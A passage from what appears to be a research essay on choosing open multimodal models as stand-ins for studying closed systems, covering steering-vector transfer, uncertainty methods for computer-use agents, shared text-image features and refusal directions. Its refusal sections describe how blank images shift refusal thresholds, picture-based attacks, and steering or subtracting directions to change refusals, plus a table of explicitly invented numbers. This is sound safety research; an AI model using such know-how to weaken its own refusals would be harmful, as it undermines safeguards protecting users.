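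Qwen3-VL is also an easy case, since it began as a text model and trained on captioned images. Murphy and Brostow therefore tried image classifiers that had never seen text. Transferred vectors still had a detectable effect in both directions, but it was only 20–23% as large as the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. They found no such agreement for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Repeating the experiment on Gemma 4 12B would show whether the text directions also work in a model that learned raw image patches from scratch.

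### From open models to closed ones

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested whether a practical recommendation carries over from open models to closed ones. A computer-use agent is given a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the settings menu", and decides where to click. Since a wrong click can do damage, users want a warning when the agent is likely to be wrong. One method is to ask the agent how confident it is. Another is to have it answer several times and check whether the clicks land in the same place.

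The team ranked these methods by how well they separated wrong clicks from right ones, then compared the rankings across models using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They used eight methods that need no access to a model's internals, so the comparison was the same for every system.

| Comparison on the same eight methods | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Four open models with each other, same dataset | 0.616 |
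| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with three closed models, same dataset | 0.08 (95% interval −0.219 to 0.373) |
| Closed models and datasets with each other | 0.127 |

The closed models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the upper end of the interval is well below the agreement among the open models. A developer who tested warning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-72B could easily choose a poor one for Gemini. On one dataset, asking for a confidence rating separated Gemini's wrong clicks from its right ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.966 where chance is 0.5. The best method of that kind scored 0.633 for Qwen.

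The correlation with Qwen varied widely around this average, from −0.76 to 0.88 across the 12 combinations of closed model and dataset. Two correlations were significantly positive, both for Claude, and two were significantly negative, one for Gemini and one for GPT-5.4. The rankings are noisy because they cover only eight methods.

The contrast between open and closed models also depends partly on which models the team chose. Three of the four open models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL line, which probably raises their agreement. The closed models hardly agreed with one another either, so the low figure may reflect differences between developers more than any trait closed systems share.

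These results are about behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it. If Qwen and Gemini located a button in the same way internally, but Google had trained Gemini to give accurate confidence ratings, the best warning method would still differ between them. Two unrelated mechanisms could also produce similar patterns of uncertainty. Accuracy affects the rankings too, and it differed widely on the dataset where Gemini's confidence ratings did so well, with Gemini clicking correctly 44.7% of the time and Qwen 92.7%. The study is a good reason to test a recommendation on the closed system before relying on it, but it isn't evidence against the claim that a mechanism in Qwen also exists in Gemini.

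### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Developers can look for mechanisms directly in their closed models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One of these features responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoders had learned from text alone. Other features, such as one for tourist attractions, also responded to both text and images.

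This is rare direct evidence that a closed model uses some of the same features to represent a pictured object and its name. It doesn't show how Claude acquired those features, since they could arise in either an adapted model or a jointly pretrained one. The team chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, and used text examples to measure how specific it was. Anthropic also withheld the model's size.

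Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) has since described features that respond to eyes in prose, in faces typed with keyboard characters, and in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. The researchers found such features in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eye features responded to a circle in the code only after an earlier circle had established a face. Turning down a "say smile" feature made Sonnet 4.5 draw a frown. Features that predict what to write next steered the drawings better than features that respond to what is already there, so recognising a smile and drawing one may depend on partly different features. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, and they don't show how Claude processes a photograph, because the model receives every drawing as text.

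The closest parallel in an open model is Venhoff and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2's text features describe pictures well in its later layers. They had frozen the language model, so the shared features can't have come from training it on images. The mixed neighbourhoods that Kachko and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL also suggest shared features. The overlap between image and text directions in Gemma 4 12B is consistent with shared features but doesn't identify any.

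Chameleon looks like the worst match because of its large modality gap, but it could still have a few features shared between text and images. To find out, researchers could train an autoencoder on Chameleon's middle-layer activations for text, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet, and see which features respond to a photograph of a dog. Running the same experiment on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 12B would show which of the three most resembles Claude 3 Sonnet in this respect.

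## Which questions each open model can answer

No open model suits every question about a closed system. Gemma 4 12B outputs only text, so it can't be used to study image generation, and Janus-Pro doesn't accept audio. Nobody seems to have published a guide that matches models to questions, so the procedure, choices and ratings below are a proposal based on the experiments and disclosures already described.

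### Choosing models in six steps

1. State the question narrowly. "How does Gemini see?" is too vague to test. "When Gemini 3 Pro names the animal in a photograph, does its answer depend on the end-of-image token?" has a yes-or-no answer.
2. List the design features that could change the answer. The usual candidates are training route, input route, types of output, size, and post-training (the instruction, safety and reasoning training that follows pretraining).
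3. Find out which of these the developer has disclosed. Google says that Gemini 3 Pro returns only text and routes tokens through experts, but not whether it has an image encoder.
4. Choose open models that match the disclosed features and differ in the undisclosed ones. Here that means at least one model with an encoder and one without.
5. Attribute to the closed system only what holds in all of them.
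6. Derive a prediction that users can check through the closed system's interface, and try the check on the open models first.

Simple arithmetic explains the fifth step. Let $p$ be the probability that the closed system has an encoder, $q_1$ the chance that it shows the mechanism if it does, and $q_2$ the chance if it doesn't. Then

$$P = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_2$$

If open models with and without encoders show the mechanism equally often, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are about the same and $p$ barely affects the answer, so the researcher doesn't need to know what Google hasn't disclosed. If $q_1$ were, for example, 0.9 and $q_2$ were 0.2, the answer could lie anywhere between those values, depending on $p$. Even when the open models agree, they may all share some feature, such as modest size, that the closed system lacks.

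### Refusal studies that compare several models

Some research on refusal already uses many models as a robustness check. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to written requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The picture clearly changed the models' readiness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, making them stricter in ten and more lenient in seven.

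Adding a picture often changes how frequently a model refuses requests, but in no general direction. The same picture raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1% in Qwen3-VL-2B and lowered them from 43.6% to 20.2% in MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off. Someone who had studied only Qwen3-VL-2B might have concluded that pictures make models cautious.

Post-training belongs on the list of features because another pair of models in that study reacted to the blank picture in opposite ways. The picture raised refusals of harmless requests from 50.3% to 77.6% in the Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B and lowered them from 50.8% to 27.8% in the Thinking edition. The two editions share an architecture, so neither the encoder nor the input route can explain the difference.

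In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) intervened at three layers in each of five adapted models. They measured the average change that a harmless picture makes to the residual stream, then subtracted it while the models processed picture-based attacks. In 13 of the 15 cases, this restored more refusals than subtracting a random direction of the same size. The gain averaged 41 percentage points when they counted stock refusal phrases, but only 8 when another language model judged the replies, so the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

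They also conclude that the direction is specific to each architecture, because the versions from LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly perpendicular and neither worked in the other model. That goes too far, because they copied the direction between the models without fitting the kind of map that Armstrong and colleagues used for text.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a refusal direction from text acts on pictures. For each of five models, the researchers built a refusal direction from written requests and used it to steer the model as it captioned images. Refusals of unsafe images rose in all five, from 14.2% to 78.5% in Qwen3-VL and from 22.9% to 51.1% in Qwen3.5. Refusals of safe images stayed between 0.6% and 10.3%.

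This worked only after the researchers subtracted the average vector for plain coloured images, because pictures of any kind, safe or not, already lay partly along the refusal direction. Without that step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The result for Qwen3.5 is less clear than the others because its accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

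Qwen3-VL is an adapted model and Qwen3.5 is probably jointly pretrained, so the transfer probably holds across two training routes. But all five models tested have image encoders, and Chameleon, Emu3 and Gemma 4 12B remain untested.

### The refusal question, worked through

To test whether the same internal direction makes Gemini 3 Pro refuse both written requests and requests about pictures, researchers first need to define refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes refusing for safety from declining because the picture doesn't contain the answer. If a model declines because a label is too blurred to read, including that reply would inflate the number of safety refusals.

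The features most likely to matter are training route, input route, expert routing and post-training. Google has disclosed only the expert routing, though Gemini 3 Pro is probably jointly pretrained. That suggests five stand-ins:

- Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has expert routing and an encoder
- Gemma 4 12B, which has neither
- Qwen3.5-9B, which has an encoder and comes from another developer
- the Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B, which cover adapted models and two kinds of post-training

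The experiment needs only harmless requests, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife with the question "What is this for?" Adding a working refusal direction should make the model decline to answer. For each model, the researchers build one direction from written requests and one from requests about pictures, and draw a random direction of the same size. They then compute

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

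where each $r$ is the share of requests the model refuses after they add that direction. A score of 1 means that the direction from text works as well as the one from pictures, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* uses another control worth adopting: build a direction in the usual way after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels.

**All the numbers in this table are invented** and assume 200 requests per model. In case A the models agree, and in case B their results differ by training route.

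| Model | Training route | Random | Picture | Text, case A | $s$, case A | Text, case B | $s$, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | adapted | 6% | 74% | 62% | 0.82 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | adapted | 5% | 68% | 54% | 0.78 | 54% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | probably joint | 8% | 72% | 60% | 0.81 | 18% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 12B | from scratch | 4% | 64% | 52% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.10 |
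| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | probably joint | 5% | 70% | 55% | 0.77 | 16% | 0.17 |

In case A, the scores range from 0.77 to 0.82. With 200 requests, a refusal rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The effect persists across changes in training route, input route, expert routing and post-training. From this, the researchers could claim that Gemini 3 Pro probably has a refusal direction that acts on both written requests and pictures, but they couldn't identify the layer or predict the strength of the effect.

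Case B is harder to interpret. Qwen3.5-9B has an encoder, as Qwen3-VL does, yet it scores like Gemma 4 12B, so the encoder doesn't explain the split in scores. Training route seems the likely cause, but both adapted rows are editions of Qwen3-VL, so the split could be peculiar to that model. The next step would be to add Llama 3.2 Vision, an adapted model from a different developer.

Suppose it also scores high. The researchers might then put the chance that the direction carries over at 0.85 for an adapted system and 0.10 for a jointly pretrained one. If they are 80% sure that Gemini 3 Pro is jointly pretrained, the overall chance is

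$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.25$$

In case B, if we are 50% sure that Gemini 3 Pro learned text and images together from the start, the chance that its text refusal direction also works on pictures is 0.475. Case B supports only a conditional claim, that if the model did learn them together, the direction probably has little effect on pictures. In case A, the chance is 0.85 for both kinds of system, so it doesn't depend on how Google trained the model.

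For the last step, nobody outside Google can add a vector to Gemini, but a user can add a written instruction to be cautious. If one direction governs both kinds of refusal, the instruction should shift both by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues measure such shifts with a threshold borrowed from signal detection theory:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

$H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A lower threshold $c$ means the model refuses more readily. In another invented example, the instruction raises refusals of harmless written requests from 10% to 30% and of harmful ones from 80% to 93%. The threshold falls from 0.22 to −0.48, a shift of 0.70. If the direction is shared, the threshold for requests about pictures should also fall by roughly 0.7.

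The researchers need to use the same pictures with and without the instruction, because even a blank picture can move the threshold. They should also run this check on the open models. In case B, the instruction should shift picture refusals strongly in Qwen3-VL and only slightly in Gemma 4 12B. If it shifts them equally in both, the models can follow the instruction by some other path, and the check can't distinguish the two possibilities in Gemini. A separate safety filter that blocks requests before they reach the model could hide the shift altogether.

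### How image content reaches a text answer

Gemma 4 12B is the best choice for questions about Gemini 3 Pro, since Google trained it from scratch on several modalities and it returns only text. Qwen3-VL-8B makes a good contrast because it has an encoder and began as a text model. Chameleon can serve as a third model for anyone who suspects the closed system processes images as discrete tokens. Serra and colleagues ran their 7B Chameleon experiments on a single 40-gigabyte processor, so studying it takes little hardware.

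Harwath and colleagues describe Gemma 4 12B's standard prompt layout as text first, then images, then sound. For a knockout test, the question has to follow the picture instead, because text that comes before a picture can't attend to it and the test would block nothing.

If neither Gemma nor Qwen3-VL relies on the end-of-image token when naming animals, researchers can say that Gemini 3 Pro probably doesn't rely on it for that task either. If only one of them does, whether Gemini does depends on an undisclosed feature. Nobody has run the test on Gemma, so no claim about Gemini is justified yet.

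Serra and colleagues' fine-tuned Chameleon, which no longer depends on its gate, could help with the outside check. Researchers could look for questions that the fine-tuned and original models answer differently, perhaps ones about several small details at once, and then ask Gemini those questions. Such questions may be hard to find, since removing the gate left scores on ordinary captioning and question answering roughly unchanged.

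### Whether a word and a picture share features

Gemma 4 12B is again the first choice, because a feature it uses for both the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog can't have been inherited from an earlier text-only model. Qwen3-VL-8B is the contrasting model, and Kachko and colleagues have already mapped some of its mixed neighbourhoods.

Researchers should use their neighbourhood method as well as comparing vectors directly, which can miss much of what words and pictures share.

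Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both words and pictures, and several adapted models show signs of such features. Gemini therefore probably has some shared features too, but we can't tell from this evidence how many it has or whether "dog" is one of them. A positive result in Gemma 4 12B would strengthen the case by extending it to a model with a different training history.

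There is no obvious way to tell from outside whether a system connects pictures with words through shared features or by translating one set of features into another. Any system that can caption a photograph must connect them somewhere, but we can't tell from the captions which method it uses.

### Whether a model plans a picture before drawing it

Gemini 3 Pro doesn't return images, so GPT-4o is the natural target. OpenAI's 2024 description of it as a single network doesn't specify how it generates images. Janus-Pro is the best stand-in because researchers can interrupt it between image codes. Show-o2 offers a contrast because it uses a diffusion-like method, and Emu3-Stage1 would add a model trained from scratch. The gate in Chameleon and Emu3 is no guide here because Serra and colleagues studied only how images influence text, not how text influences images.

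If probes in both Janus-Pro and Show-o2 predict the layout better than the prompt and the unfinished picture do, the strongest claim would be that models using either method can hold layout information before it appears in the picture. That GPT-4o does the same would be a hypothesis, with no good way to test it from outside the model. A coherent picture isn't evidence of a plan, because a model can fit each new patch to the ones it has already drawn.

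### Whether tone of voice affects decisions

Users can test on the closed system itself whether a caller's tone of voice changes its decision. They can play it the sentence "I've been waiting for this refund" in a calm voice and in a furious one, and count how often it offers to transfer the caller to a person in each case. An open stand-in is useful for explaining how the voice changed the decision.

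Qwen3-Omni is the best match if the closed system has an audio encoder, as the first Gemini models effectively did. Its Thinker receives the encoded sound and writes the decision, so researchers can leave out the Talker. Gemma 4 12B provides a contrast because it takes in raw sound. A classifier that Harwath and colleagues trained on its first 12 layers recognised speakers' emotions 66.8% of the time, close to the 67.6% for the larger HuBERT speech encoder and far above the 35.4% for plain spectrogram features. Those layers therefore contain information about emotion, but this doesn't show that the model's decisions depend on it.

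To test that, researchers could replace the sound vectors from the furious recording with those from the calm one. If the decision changes in both models, they can claim that a similar effect in Gemini 3 Pro probably passes through its representation of the sound. But a hidden transcriber that adds the label "angry" could also explain the effect. Researchers can build such a transcriber around an open text model and look for recordings, perhaps of mild irritation, on which this system behaves differently from the models that receive sound.

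Muse Spark Open might eventually be useful for checking results on a larger model. gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026) reports that it accepts audio, but Meta's release announcement doesn't list its inputs, so researchers would need to confirm audio support before planning a study around it.

### How a highly capable agent uses screenshots

Here ability matters more than a clean training history, because a model that can't complete long tasks won't show the behaviour being studied. Muse Spark Open is the best choice. In Meta's demonstration, it operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve from start to finish, inspecting the footage frame by frame. Qwen3-VL is a practical model to compare it with, and searching it for candidate layers takes less compute.

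Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That setup must store each parameter in roughly 10 bits or fewer, so a group that uses it should repeat its main result at full precision.

One manageable question is whether the agent finds a button by its label, its icon or its position. Researchers can make two screenshots that differ only in the labels and patch the vectors at the button's image positions from one run into the other. If the click follows the label in both open models, researchers can predict that swapping two labels in a screenshot will redirect GPT-6 Astra's clicks, and then test that prediction.

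A successful prediction would support the claim that Astra relies on labels, but not that it uses the same layers. The claim could be stronger for Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.2, because Muse Spark Open is closely related to it. Kumar and colleagues' results on wrong clicks suggest that other closed agents need to be tested directly.

### Eight models and six questions

In the table, "best" and "contrast" mark the choices made above. "Useful" marks a reasonable additional model, and "limited" marks one that could support only a narrow claim. "No" means the model lacks a necessary input, output or ability.

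| Model | Image content to text | Shared features | Refusal | Planning a picture | Tone of voice | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Useful: has a known gate and a version without it | Useful: a hard case, with a large modality gap | Limited: safety-tuned, but reads images as codes | Limited: draws only through Anole | No: takes in no sound | No: its codes lose small print |
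| Emu3 | Limited: researchers found the gate in a modified version | Useful: trained from scratch, with a large modality gap | Limited: Stage1 has no instruction tuning | Useful: Stage1 draws and was trained from scratch | No: takes in no sound | No: weak understanding and long image sequences |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Limited: has no image positions in its text stream | Useful: its text layers never trained on images | Useful: a second adapted model, from another developer | No: returns only text | No: takes in no sound | Limited: a 2024 model, well behind current agents |
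| Qwen3-VL | Contrast: adapted, with an encoder | Contrast: has mapped mixed neighbourhoods | Contrast: two editions reveal effects of post-training | No: returns only text | No: takes in no sound | Contrast: reads documents and comes in several sizes |
| Janus-Pro | Limited: separate inputs for reading and drawing | Useful: can compare reading with drawing | Limited: no known study of its refusals | Best: draws in steps that researchers can interrupt | No: takes in no sound | No: designed for small pictures |
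| Qwen3-Omni | Useful: adds sound to the comparison | Useful: can compare words, pictures and sounds | Useful: could extend the test to speech | No: returns text and speech | Best: an encoder feeds the network that decides | Limited: only 3 billion active parameters |
| Gemma 4 12B | Best: joint training and text output | Best: never a text-only model | Best: would add a model without an encoder | No: returns only text | Contrast: takes in raw sound | Limited: needs a high token limit to read small print |
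| Muse Spark Open | Limited: Meta hasn't disclosed its training order | Useful: a later check at large scale | Limited: has extra safety training | No: not known to return images | Limited: sound input needs confirming | Best: designed for long agent tasks |
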